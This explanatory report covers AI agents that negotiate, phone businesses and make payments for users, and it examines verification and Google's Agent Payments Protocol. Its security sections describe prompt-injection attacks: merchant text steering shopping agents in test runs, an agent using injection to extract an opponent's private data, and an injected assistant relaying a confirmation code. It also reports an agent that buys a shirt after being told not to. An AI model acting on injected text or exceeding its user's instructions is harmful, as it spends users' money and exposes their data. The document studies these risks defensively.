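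Anthropic is considering how its agents should handle such cases. 凤凰网 reports that the company has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while reaching a fair result, and that it is working on norms for negotiations between models. It is weighing how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. Some suspicion is warranted. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, and in one of them an agent used prompt injection to try to extract private information from its opponent. Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. The company declined to comment on the report.

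A signed document would help settle arguments about what Maya had authorised, but it could not show that she wanted a particular bicycle. To find that out, the agent would have to show her the deal before closing it, which the Project Deal agents never did. She would turn down the small bicycle when she saw the frame size. She would have much more trouble spotting a poor price, because $118 is within her limit and the screen would not show that the seller would have taken $90.

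## Assistants and interception on phone calls

Agents that bargain in writing leave a record that both sides can check. On the phone, the other side hears only a voice. It may not know whether the caller is a person, and it usually knows even less about whom the caller is acting for.

### Google Duplex and the promise to disclose

The argument over assistants that make phone calls began in May 2018, when Google played recordings of Duplex, an assistant that phones businesses to book appointments for its users. The program sounded human, and the staff who answered did not seem to realise they were talking to a machine. Critics called this deceptive, and some worried that Google would secretly record people. Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, argued that the company was late to recognise the problem. Google probably had no legal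 duty to tell people, but it promised to build disclosure into the product. Nakashima (2018), in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*, reported in June that Duplex would introduce itself as an automated assistant and say it was recording, and that human operators would stand by as a backup.

Google's use of human backup operators made its promise to identify AI callers harder to interpret. Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls* describes an early test call that November, in which the caller asked a restaurant for a reservation for "a client" and added, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded". The caller never mentioned being automated. The Verge (2018) explained that Google intended to identify every AI caller, but thought "from Google" was enough when a human operator made the call. The caller may therefore have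 been a person, but the restaurant had no way to tell. It also did not learn who the client was.

### Assistants that phone businesses in 2026

Several companies' assistants now make such calls, and most are more open about being software. Google's Gemini identifies itself as an AI, shows its user a live transcript and lets the user take over at any point, according to *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (TechSpot, 2026). In mid-November, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the feature was available only to US owners of certain Pixel phones. A few days later, Google announced a free Gemini rollout in six countries that includes phone calls, according to *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026).

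Muse, Meta's personal agent, can phone US businesses for anyone who pays at least $20 a month. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, can also call individuals who have agreed to receive its calls. Under its terms of service, as reported in *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026), the bot must say on each call that it is a virtual assistant acting on someone's behalf, and users cannot turn this disclosure off. The terms also make the user the "caller of record", responsible for following telephone law and for whatever the bot agrees to.

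Smaller services add phone calling to assistants that lack it. According to *Hai AI phone call assistant* (Foroudian, 2026), Hai Call, which is still in testing, says it is an AI calling for its user and never pretends to be that user.

These introductions tell a receptionist what is speaking but don't prove whom it speaks for, because any program can claim to be Maya's assistant. The caller's number may help a little. Gemini calls from its user's own number, so a business can check that number against its records, or call it back and expect to reach Maya. Grok Bot uses temporary numbers, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). A temporary number wouldn't match the plumber's records, even if Maya had approved the call.

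Assistants also answer calls. The Call Screen feature on Google's Pixel phones asks callers who they are and why they are calling before the owner picks up, and Apple introduced automatic screening in 2025. Both save people from many unwanted calls, but they rely on what callers say about themselves. If Maya's assistant phones a plumber who screens his calls, the plumber's screening program passes on the assistant's unverified account of who it is and why it is calling.

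### What the law requires

Disclosure rules in force in 2026 cover only some of these risks. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal law against robocalls. FCC rules require messages in an artificial voice to begin by identifying the person or business responsible for the call. A receptionist would want this information, but the FCC wrote the rules for mass calling, and it is unclear how they apply to a single call about a haircut. The 2024 ruling also did not require callers to say that a voice was AI-generated.

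The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what Google promised in 2018. Since August 2026, it has required companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that it is clear they are AI, unless this is already obvious. It does not require the system to say who it is acting for, and a business that is truthfully told the caller is an AI still cannot check the caller's authority.

### What happens when an assistant phones a call centre

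Some businesses hang up on AI assistants, while others cooperate with them. *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026) quotes a Meta employee whose insurance company kept ending the call as soon as it heard that Muse was an AI. A Meta researcher said that Muse had worked through a phone menu, waited on hold and resolved a problem with a customer-service representative. Hembree describes a video in which the technology creator Peter Yang had Grok Bot negotiate a Comcast internet bill. The bot spent about 25 minutes on the phone, turned down three attempts to sell extra services, and asked Yang to approve the final terms. Yang reported saving nearly $500 a year. Successful calls like these are more likely than failures to be posted on social media, so they are weak evidence of how often assistants succeed. Banks also report that customers'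 agents are phoning their call centres.

A refusal is understandable, since staff who cannot verify a caller may be giving account details to a thief. But refusing programs that admit to being AI creates an incentive to hide it, because a program that passes for human may get through. Meta's reaction shows how strong this incentive can be. In September it began testing a version of Muse that handed some calls to human contractors. An executive wrote that human callers had succeeded 95% to 98% of the time in some tests, more often than the AI did.

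The test reversed the problem with Duplex, because the user could now be wrong about who was speaking. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that one tester learned only after a call that a person had made it. The tester had shared information assuming that only software would see it. In another case, the transcript showed that a contractor had made a racist reference while negotiating an employee's internet bill. Meta withdrew the feature, acknowledged that it should have disclosed the contractors' role from the start, and said it would release such calls only with "proper disclosures".

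Services may also find it harder to justify hanging up on every AI when a customer cannot easily use a phone. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) asks whether British services might have to accept calls from a customer's agent as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that equality law requires organisations to make for disabled people. Loosemore fears that people who don't need the adjustment would exploit the rule, and expects services to have a few years to prepare.

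An honest assistant and a willing listener can still misunderstand each other. In Media OutReach Newswire's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026), Teng Ren, who runs the calling company AI Rudder, gives the example of a restaurant host who says, "Tuesday at… let me check", and an agent that cuts in to accept Tuesday before she has offered a time. The source is a press release for a product meant to solve this problem, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Because an agent can make this kind of mistake, a written confirmation from the restaurant is better evidence of a booking than the assistant's own report.

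### Changing the words in a live call

In all these calls, each side at least heard what the other had said. In early 2024, Chenta Lee of IBM Security demonstrated a man-in-the-middle attack that removes this assurance. Lee's *Audio-jacking* describes software that intercepted a live conversation and replaced selected words with others in a copy of the speaker's voice.

Suppose the plumber reads his account number to Maya over the phone, but she hears a different number in what sounds like his voice. The rest of the conversation is genuine, so she has little reason to be suspicious. In the IBM test, the false details were for an account that did not exist, and the speakers did not realise that anything had changed, according to Security Boulevard's *IBM Shows How Generative AI Tools Can Hijack Live Calls* (2024). Axios' *IBM researchers use AI voices to hijack phone calls* (2024) reports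 Lee's warning that the same approach could change a blood type, an allergy or an order to sell shares.

The attacker must first control something that carries the sound, such as one speaker's phone or the calling service, which makes the attack much harder than phoning someone with a false story. The demonstration shows that the substitution was possible in 2024, but the call was staged, so it doesn't show how often real speakers would notice the substitution.

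Coverage at the time linked the IBM test to a fraud in Hong Kong, in which an employee transferred $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of senior managers. Biometric Update's *Audio cloning can take over a phone call in real time* mentions both. The Hong Kong criminals impersonated people who were not in the meeting, whereas the IBM test altered what genuine speakers said.

Lee advised people to paraphrase and repeat back anything in a financial conversation that sounded wrong, and to protect their devices with precautions such as installing updates and avoiding suspicious links. Repeating a number back catches mishearing and may expose clumsy software, but Maya's reply travels over the same compromised line. If she reads back the false account number, the software could change it back to the plumber's real one, and he would confirm it.

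A live transcript has the same limitation. If Maya's assistant took the call and someone altered the audio in transit, the transcript would record the false number as the plumber's words. An attacker who controlled the assistant's service would not need to copy a human voice, because the assistant's voice is already synthetic.

### What the usual checks establish

A call centre that wants to verify a caller usually relies on the phone number, the voice or the caller's knowledge.

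Fraudsters often make a false number appear on the recipient's display. STIR/SHAKEN, a system used in the United States and Canada, has the caller's phone company attach a signed statement about the number, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature. The statement has three levels. At the highest, the caller's company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At the middle level, it vouches only that it knows the customer. At the lowest, it knows only where the call entered its network. Older parts of the telephone network cannot carry the signature.

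The signature does not cover the conversation, so it would remain valid even if software changed every word. It also doesn't identify the person or program using the line. Even if a call from Grok Bot's temporary number carried the strongest possible signature, Maya's insurer would learn nothing about her from it.

Voice recognition compares the caller's voice with a stored sample and estimates how similar they are. This made more sense before Maya's voice could be copied, since a copy may now pass. An honest assistant calling for her in its own voice should fail. In a case like the IBM test, the speaker would also have passed a check at the start of the call, because they were genuine.

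Security questions check whether the caller knows certain facts. Maya can give her assistant the answers, but those answers also protect her other accounts. A thief may also have obtained them from a data breach. During Meta's test, details meant for software could reach a contractor.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Maya's honest assistant | A thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed caller number | A phone company vouches for the number | Matches her records only if it calls from her own number | Matches if he has taken over her number |
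| Voice recognition | The voice resembles Maya's | Fails, unless it imitates her | May pass with a copy of her voice |
| Security questions | The caller knows the answers | Passes if she has shared them | Passes if he has found them out |

An honest assistant can fail most of the checks in the table, even though a thief can pass them all. If Maya's assistant passed every check, the insurer still would not know whether she had asked it to cancel her policy or only to find out what cancelling would cost.

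Some services ask the user before calling. Grok users in the US must approve each call before it starts, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*, and AI Rudder's CALL-E requires approval of the exact plan for each call. This protects well against calls that nobody wanted. But Maya gives her approval to the service, so the insurer still has only the assistant's word for it. Approval given beforehand also cannot cover an offer made during the call, so it mattered that Grok Bot went back to Yang before accepting Comcast's terms.

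### Confirmation through a second channel

The strongest defence is for the business to ask Maya directly, through a channel independent of the call. If a caller asks her insurer to send future payouts to a new bank account, the insurer can ring the number it already has for her, or send her a request in its app showing the new account. She approves or refuses that specific change. This works whether the caller was her assistant, a thief or Maya herself, and unlike the other checks, it establishes whether she wants the change.

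Before Maya sends money to an account number she heard on the phone, she can also compare it with the one on an earlier invoice, or use another device to call the plumber on a number she already had.

The two routes have to be separate. Calling back on the same compromised phone gives the attacker another chance to change what is said. A callback number given during a suspicious call is no safer, and a number from a quick search may not be either, as the fake airline lines in Google's results show. If a thief has already replaced Maya's phone number in the insurer's records, the insurer's request for confirmation will go to the thief.

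Assistants add another way for this defence to fail. Many companies confirm requests by text or email, and people increasingly let their assistants read both. If the insurer sends a code to Maya's inbox, an assistant that has misunderstood her or been misled by a prompt injection can read the code and repeat it on the call. The insurer would then record that Maya had confirmed a change she had never seen. The confirmation therefore has to go through a channel the assistant cannot use, such as an app that needs her fingerprint.

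The person confirming a request also has to read what she approves, and she is less likely to do so when requests come too often. Businesses would do better to ask for confirmation only for payments, new account details and long contracts. A restaurant can accept a table for two from an unverified assistant, because a false booking costs it little.

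## How Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's permission

Like a business that takes a call from Maya's assistant, an online shop that receives an order from it cannot tell whether she approved the request. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, Maya approves the purchase, or limits on it, on a screen that the language model does not control. Software turns her approval into a *mandate*, a digitally signed record that the shop and the payment companies check before any money moves.

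AP2 is the most developed public attempt to prove what a person has delegated to an agent, but it is still mostly a specification. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment when they set out to analyse its security in *Beyond the Mandate*, so they built their own. The sample programs that come with AP2 use mock payment companies. Shops can already sell through Google's AI search without AP2, and Google suggests adding it when agents will buy things while the user is absent.

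Existing payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a website they trust. An agent's purchase therefore raises questions about authority, intent and accountability, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. AP2 deals most directly with authority. It also supplies evidence about who is accountable, but leaves that decision to the payment networks.

### The five roles

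AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the version released in April 2026, divides the work of a purchase among five roles.

| Role | What it does | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase | Her assistant |
| Merchant | Signs the finished cart and checks that the agent may buy these items | A clothes shop |
| Credential provider | Holds her payment details and releases them for an approved purchase | Her digital wallet |
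| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment and checks that it belongs to this cart | The shop's card-processing company |
| Trusted surface | Shows her what she is approving and obtains her consent | An approval screen on her phone |

One company can play several or all of these roles. The maker of Maya's assistant might also supply the wallet and the approval screen. AP2 does not change how card networks and banks handle a payment, so her bank can still decline it or ask her for extra confirmation.

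A shop, wallet or payment processor may use a language model to communicate, but the trusted surface must not. AP2's designers think preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible, so they treat every language model in the system, including the user's own assistant, as a potential attacker. Signatures and limits must be checked by ordinary code, which always gives the same result for the same input. David C's advice on prompt injection is based on much the same reasoning.

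### Two mandates and one shared hash

Each purchase needs two mandates, because the shop and the payment companies have to check different things. The *checkout mandate* covers what Maya is buying and goes to the shop. The *payment mandate* covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to her wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Her wallet therefore does not need to receive details of what she bought.

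Separate documents create a risk that someone will take a genuine permission to pay and attach it to a different cart. To prevent this, the shop first writes down the finished cart, with its items, prices and total, and signs it. Software then computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of this signed checkout and puts the same value in both mandates:

h = H(signed checkout)

If the shop raises the price from $28 to $34 after Maya approves, the new checkout has a different hash and neither mandate matches it.

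The hash also must not reveal the cart's contents. Otherwise, a payment company could hash many likely carts and see which one matched. AP2 therefore requires the shop to use a type of signature that includes a random number, so that identical carts have different hashes.

A *closed* mandate authorises one finished purchase, while an *open* mandate sets limits on a purchase that the agent has yet to find. Older papers use the names from version 0.1, which had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate, according to developer notes from FARIGATE, a tool that checks agents' payments. Roughly, the open checkout mandate has replaced the intent mandate, and the closed checkout mandate has replaced the cart mandate.

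### When the user is present

Version 0.1 covered only purchases that the user approves on the spot, according to AP2's original roadmap. Version 0.2 keeps this mode and calls it "Human Present". If Maya is on her phone and wants a shirt, the purchase follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. Her assistant finds a shirt and fills a cart at the shop.
2. The shop writes and signs the checkout: one medium shirt, $28.
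3. The assistant asks her wallet which cards are available and picks one.
4. It drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
5. The trusted surface shows her the contents. She approves, for example with a fingerprint, and software signs both mandates and returns them to the assistant.
6. The assistant sends the payment mandate to her wallet. The wallet checks it and issues a payment token, a stand-in for her card details that works only for this purchase.
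7. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current cart and requests payment.
8. The payment processor checks the payment mandate and confirms that its hash matches the cart.
9. The processor and the shop each sign a receipt.

The assistant passes the documents from one party to the next, but it cannot alter them without invalidating a signature. It might have chosen a bad shirt, but Maya sees the shirt and the price before she approves.

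In this mode, AP2 offers little more protection than an ordinary online checkout. According to its specification, a traditional checkout can often do the same job, because the user approves the finished cart either way. The main gain is a signed record of what she approved, which the shop or a card network can consult if she later disputes the charge.

### The screen outside the language model

The record is only as reliable as the screen where Maya gives her approval. This trusted surface can be a non-AI part of the assistant's own app, a separate wallet or banking app, or a feature of her phone or browser. In one AP2 sample, the approval screen shows the name, quantity and price of the item, an "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" for $150.

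That sample sends the text for the screen and the mandates as two separate items, so the approval software must make sure they match. AP2 guarantees that no language model runs the screen, but not that the screen is accurate. Aviv and colleagues therefore list faithful display as a security requirement that each deployment must meet.

Maya's mandates can be signed in two ways. In one, an organisation such as a bank issues her a digital credential, and the approval software uses it to sign the mandates. The shop needs to trust only the issuer, and she can use the same credential with many assistants. In the other, the company that makes the assistant signs with its own key after she approves on its screen. This is simpler, but every shop has to decide whether it trusts that company, and the company has to prevent the language model from accessing the key.

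A mandate described as "user-signed" may therefore contain no signature from the user. If Maya says she never approved a purchase and the assistant's maker says she did, the main evidence of her consent may be a document that the maker signed. A credential from her bank would be more independent evidence.

### When the user is absent

The larger change in version 0.2 is a mode called "Human Not Present". Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. In this mode, Maya approves limits in advance, and the agent signs for the purchase itself:

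1. She describes the task. The assistant repeats back what it thinks she wants and drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface shows her the limits, she approves them, and software signs both mandates. Each contains the assistant's public key, so a thief who copied a mandate could not use it without the assistant's secret key.
3. Maya puts her phone away.
4. The assistant finds a product and fills a cart, and the shop signs the checkout.
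5. The assistant writes two closed mandates for this cart and signs them with its own key. Each contains the hash of the checkout and another hash that ties it to the open mandate she approved.
6. Her wallet receives the open and closed payment mandates, checks one against the other and issues a payment token.
7. The shop does the same with the checkout mandates and then requests payment. The signed receipts follow as before.

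An open checkout mandate can limit which shops the agent may use, which items it may buy and how many. An open payment mandate can limit the payee, the card, the amount and the date. For regular purchases, it can also limit how often the agent buys and how much it spends in total. The agent has to show each party only the relevant part. If Maya approves three shops, none of them needs to see the names of the other two.

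Developers can add their own limits, but software that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as unmet. This stops a shop from ignoring a limit it doesn't understand, although it will also block some purchases that Maya would have wanted. The shop can then return an error that brings her back to approve the finished cart herself.

A user's permission to buy one shirt should not be usable to buy two, so the assistant may not reuse a mandate until it has a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Ordinary code around the language model must enforce this rule. Wallets, networks and payment processors may also reject duplicates, but AP2 does not require them to. This is an odd choice, because the design treats the assistant as a potential attacker yet relies heavily on the assistant's maker to stop its own product from reusing mandates.

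A short lifetime also limits the damage. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. In its sample purchase of $199 trainers, the mandate has a $200 maximum and lasts one hour.

### A shirt for up to $30

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to buy a certain blue shirt, in medium, for no more than $30. The shop sells the shirt in three sizes, each with its own product ID. She approves an open payment mandate with a maximum of $30 and an open checkout mandate for one shirt. The result depends on whether the checkout mandate lists all three IDs or only the one for the medium.

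| Cart | If the mandate lists all three sizes | If it lists only the medium |
|---|---|---|
| Medium shirt at $34 | Fails | Fails |
| Medium shirt at $28 | Passes | Passes |
| Medium shirt at $28, plus $4 for delivery | Fails | Fails |
| Medium shirt at $28, plus $2 socks | Fails | Fails |
| Small shirt at $28 | Passes | Fails |

Her wallet rejects the $34 shirt because the total is above her maximum, which applies to the whole payment, including delivery. The shop rejects the cart with the socks, even though it comes to exactly $30, because the mandate does not cover socks.

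The small shirt passes because the broader mandate doesn't exclude it. Every signature is valid and the price is within the limit, but Maya gets a shirt that doesn't fit. AP2's built-in limits have no field for size. The sample with the trainers gets around this by using a product ID specific to one size, a women's 9.

Product IDs work well when Maya knows what she wants and where to buy it. If she asks for any nice blue shirt in medium, her assistant would have to list every acceptable ID in advance or leave out the limit on items, in which case a $28 hat from an approved shop would also pass. One of the documentation's examples has the same problem. A user wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for at most $1,000, and AP2 can limit the price but has no limit for distance from the stage. A shop that is unsure what the user wants can require her to return and confirm, but then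 the agent can't complete the purchase in her absence.

Even a narrow list requires some trust in the assistant. Each item has a title that a person can read, but the shop's software compares only the IDs. If the assistant pairs the title "Blue shirt, medium" with the ID of the small shirt, the software will accept the small one.

AP2 requires the maximum amount to be a whole number of cents. One sample correctly shows $200 as 20000, but another has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that confused the two units would be wrong by a factor of 100. Mistakes like this are common in drafts and easy to fix, but they suggest that AP2 needs more testing before people rely on it.

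AP2 has one advantage for a buyer who is bargaining: the shop signs its price before the assistant presents any mandate, so the protocol doesn't require the assistant to tell the shop beforehand that Maya would pay $30. Her assistant could still mention the figure while haggling, as many agents did in Liu's benchmark.

The shop and the wallet can verify only a set of limits, although AP2's stated principle is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". The limits match Maya's intent only if the assistant understood her, wrote down everything that mattered and showed it to her clearly, and if she read it.

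### "Find it, but do not buy it"

A purchase can also go wrong when there is no mandate. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, whose doctoral research used data-breach records, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway.

The user disputes the charge. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the payment service's show a charge, and the agent company's show the instruction not to buy. All of them may be accurate, but no record connects the charge to the task.

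Luitel traces the problem to standing permission. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and the access token from then still lets the agent check out. The user's new instruction applies only to today's task, and it stays inside the agent company's systems. The shop sees a valid token and fills the order.

Luitel sets out five conditions for records that could settle such a dispute. AP2 meets several of them for purchases made through its mandates.

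| Luitel's condition | How far AP2 meets it |
|---|---|
| A verifiable tie between the user's account, the agent at that time and the task | Ties the user's approval to the agent's key and a set of limits, but has no rule for keeping the original request |
| Limits specific to the task | Yes, for purchases |
| A verifiable link between the records of the whole transaction | Yes, from the approved limits to the cart, payment and receipts |
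| A check before each action | Only before a purchase |
| Records that reveal any later change | Yes, through signatures, but with no rule on how long to keep them |

For the shirt, Luitel would have the agent's company turn the request into limits that other systems can enforce: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and pass no purchasing power to another agent. The user would see and approve these limits before the agent started. AP2 has no mandate for a task like this. An agent that isn't allowed to buy just has no mandate, which prevents a purchase only if the shop refuses to sell to agents without one.

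Many shops would probably not refuse, at least for now. AP2 lets a shop reply that it does not support mandates, and the purchase can then move to an ordinary checkout. This is harmless if Maya completes the checkout herself. But if her assistant still has a token for her account and her saved card, it could place the order there without AP2's limits, so signed mandates protect her only once that older, looser permission is removed.

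A narrower access token, one that allows searching but not checkout, would be a more direct remedy. If the shop offered one, the agent could not buy the shirt, however it interpreted the instruction. The user would have the small inconvenience of granting a second token to buy something. Luitel adds that the AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, would require records of agents' actions but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

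### Verifiable Intent and the move to the FIDO Alliance

Google no longer develops the specification alone. On 28 April 2026 it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which let people log in without a password. The same day, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that Mastercard was contributing Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard and Google had developed together.

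PYMNTS reported in *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* that Mastercard had introduced Verifiable Intent that March. It combines the user's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record, according to an article carried by the FIDO Alliance. The user has to complete a biometric check, such as a fingerprint scan, before the agent can buy anything. Shops, card networks and banks can each see only the details they need from the record.

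Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 sets out how a user's permission is expressed and passed between companies, while Verifiable Intent provides proof of that permission that each company can check. In practice the two overlap, since AP2's mandates are already signed evidence. But Verifiable Intent can work with other payment protocols, so a bank could use it even if the shop had never adopted AP2.

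Two groups within the alliance are doing the work:

- The Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, which is new, deals with how people delegate actions to agents and how a website can tell an authorised agent from an impostor. At launch, its chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.
- The Payments Technical Working Group is writing specifications for purchases by agents, with AP2 and Verifiable Intent as its starting point. Its chairs come from Mastercard and Visa.

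The members include competing companies, which makes shops more likely to accept the result. These companies also make agents or process payments, so they have a stake in what counts as proof of consent. The chairs listed in FIDO's announcement include no consumer group.

Neither group appears to have published a specification for agents yet. FIDO Alliance's public project page, *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, lists only work under way. In September, Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, said in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the main tasks were still ahead, including letting users authorise an agent securely and letting shops verify that authority. The alliance released working documents around its Authenticate 2026 conference, but they were for digital wallets. Developers who want to build on AP2 today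 therefore have to use version 0.2, which could change as the group revises it.

In a parallel effort by the card industry, EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that the framework would give the companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer had authorised. Kaushik warns that, without coordination, protocols will represent consent and limits in different ways. A shop might then accept Maya's $30 limit in one format but be unable to read it in another.

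## Tests of the Agent Payments Protocol

Researchers published three tests of AP2 in 2026. All three found that a valid signature on a mandate shows that someone authorised a purchase and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the purchase is what the user wanted.

AP2's signatures protect a purchase only after signing. Before that, Maya's assistant reads listings, compares offers and fills a cart. Merchants write most of what it reads. If a merchant's text misleads the assistant into filling the cart badly, the signatures on it will still be valid.

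Two other papers support this conclusion. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which examines the evidence that shops' websites offer to agents, notes that mandates are strong evidence of the facts they contain, but not that the cart matches the request. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, found a related problem without fooling a language model. Steps that were each valid could add up to a payment or delivery that did not match what the user had authorised. The researchers translated the rules of AP2 and three other payment protocols into a form that Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, could search for violations. Of their 86 cases, 40 were new inconsistencies, and the other 46 were already known or served to calibrate the method.

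### Thirty runs with one shopping task

The earliest of the three tests appeared in January. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system on version 0.1 of AP2, with separate agents for the shopper, merchant, wallet and payment processor. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every run, the user wanted basketball shoes for outdoor use.

| Condition | Who is dishonest | Result in ten runs |
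|---|---|---|
| Normal shopping | Nobody | No irrelevant product came first |
| Manipulated listing | A merchant | The merchant's product came first in all 10 |
| Manipulated request | The user | The system exposed another user's data in 2 |

With so few runs, a result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 100%, and two out of ten with anything from about 6% to 51%. Even these ranges apply only to the same request, model and handwritten attacks. A different product or model could give quite different results.

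The perfect score also overstates the harm. The ranking clearly contradicted the user's wishes in only 6 of the 10 runs. In the other 4, the promoted shoes partly fitted the request, so it is less clear that the manipulation caused their ranking. The user also still had to approve the cart before any purchase.

The sample supports the conclusion that a merchant's text can change the ranking in a shopping agent built on AP2, and that the protocol's signatures do not prevent this. Debi and colleagues call their work an initial evaluation and recommend larger tests.

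### A catalogue of 48 threats

In August, Aviv and colleagues published *Beyond the Mandate*, a much broader analysis of version 0.2, which had added protections against the reuse of mandates. They followed a purchase through five phases, from setting up the keys to storing the receipts, and asked who could interfere, through which component, with what access and for what purpose. They identified 48 threats and grouped them by what fails first.

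| What fails | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's understanding of the purchase | 10 | A mandate allows more than the user asked for |
| Proof of who authorised something | 9 | A thief signs with a stolen key |
| Software and directories that others rely on | 13 | A false directory entry leads the assistant to an impostor |
| The state of the transaction | 9 | One permission pays for two purchases |
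| Accountability afterwards | 7 | A marketplace's name hides the seller who set the terms |

AP2 leaves companies free to arrange their agents as they like, and the arrangement affects the risk. The analysis covers five:

- one shopping agent and one merchant agent
- the same pair, each with its own server for outside tools
- a team of agents on each side
- a marketplace that stands in front of several sellers
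- a single tool server that both sides use

If the buyer and the seller share a tool server, an attacker who controls it can influence both of them in the same purchase, which is impossible when each has its own server.

To rank the threats, Aviv and colleagues averaged two ratings out of ten. One measures technical severity. The other measures how far features of AI agents, such as autonomy and unpredictability, make the problem worse. They then reduced the result slightly because the attacks were demonstrations and nobody had seen them in real products:

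score = 0.97 × (technical severity + agent amplification) / 2

A score of 7 or more counts as high. Misleading an agent before it prepares the mandate has a severity of 8.3 and an amplification of 6.5, which gives 7.2. Reusing a mandate is technically more severe, at 8.9, but its amplification is only 4.0 with a single agent, so it scores 6.3 and counts as medium. Eight of the 48 threats were high in at least one arrangement. A serious attack can score below 7 just because it has little to do with AI, so a company should not treat the other 40 as minor.

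### Five demonstrations on a test bed

Aviv and colleagues built their test bed to cover all five arrangements. Five demonstrations on it covered all eight high-rated threats.

| Effect of the attack | Proposed fix |
|---|---|
| A user who wants to spend at most $50 on a camera approves up to $80, payable to anyone | The approval screen shows the exact maximum, says when there is no limit on the payee, and refuses a maximum above the user's own |
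| A competing shop gets a wallet to perform operations reserved for others | Every request to a tool carries a signature that identifies the caller and its role |
| One shop obtains a payment credential that belongs to a rival's customer | The wallet company labels each credential with its shop and checks who is asking |
| A purchase falls back to version 0.1 and loses the newer protections | The assistant stops unless the version matches exactly |
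| A fraudster with a stolen card avoids an extra identity check | Wallets and payment processors reject risk information without an authorised signature |

The camera purchase is the closest to Maya's situation. The approval screen shows the $80 limit but presents the extra $30 as room for costs at checkout, and the user accepts this explanation. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is genuine and the payment is within the signed limit, but the limit is wrong.

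These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but the paper gives no success rates. Each attack depends on a weakness in the test bed that a careful company might avoid, though at least one, the unsigned risk information, is also in Google's reference code. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that future products may not fail in the same way.

### Independent raters check the scores

One person had assigned all the original scores, so the team asked eight independent raters from universities and industry to rescore 25 of the threats. All eight rated the same five threats, and each half of the group also rated a different set of ten, for a total of 120 ratings. The raters judged 21 factors for each threat and never saw the resulting score, so they could not choose a band such as "high" directly. In 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%), the threat fell in the same band as before.

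The formal measures of agreement vary more than that figure suggests. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98 out of 1, but near misses raise that score a lot. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Agreement was probably good, but less certain than the AC2 score implies. The raters also used the team's own scoring guide. Their answers show that other people can reproduce the scores, but not that a "high" threat leads to larger financial losses than a "medium" one.

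The team also checked for threats missing from the catalogue by running STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to list the threats to a system. The catalogue already covered all 124 scenarios the program produced, while the program missed 16 of the catalogue's 48 threats. This is encouraging, but the team ran the program only once per arrangement and gave it their own description of AP2.

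Aviv and colleagues also wrote a scanner that searches an AP2 product for the threats in the catalogue. On the test bed, it found 14 of the 18 applicable threats. The four it missed are all in the group where someone misleads the agent about the purchase.

### Three ways a merchant's text can change a purchase

Misleading the agent is the subject of the September study. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested Google's unmodified reference code for version 0.2. In their tests, the user, the assistant and the wallet are all honest, and a dishonest merchant controls only the text it sends to the assistant and the carts it signs. They measured three effects:

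| Effect | Model | Runs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
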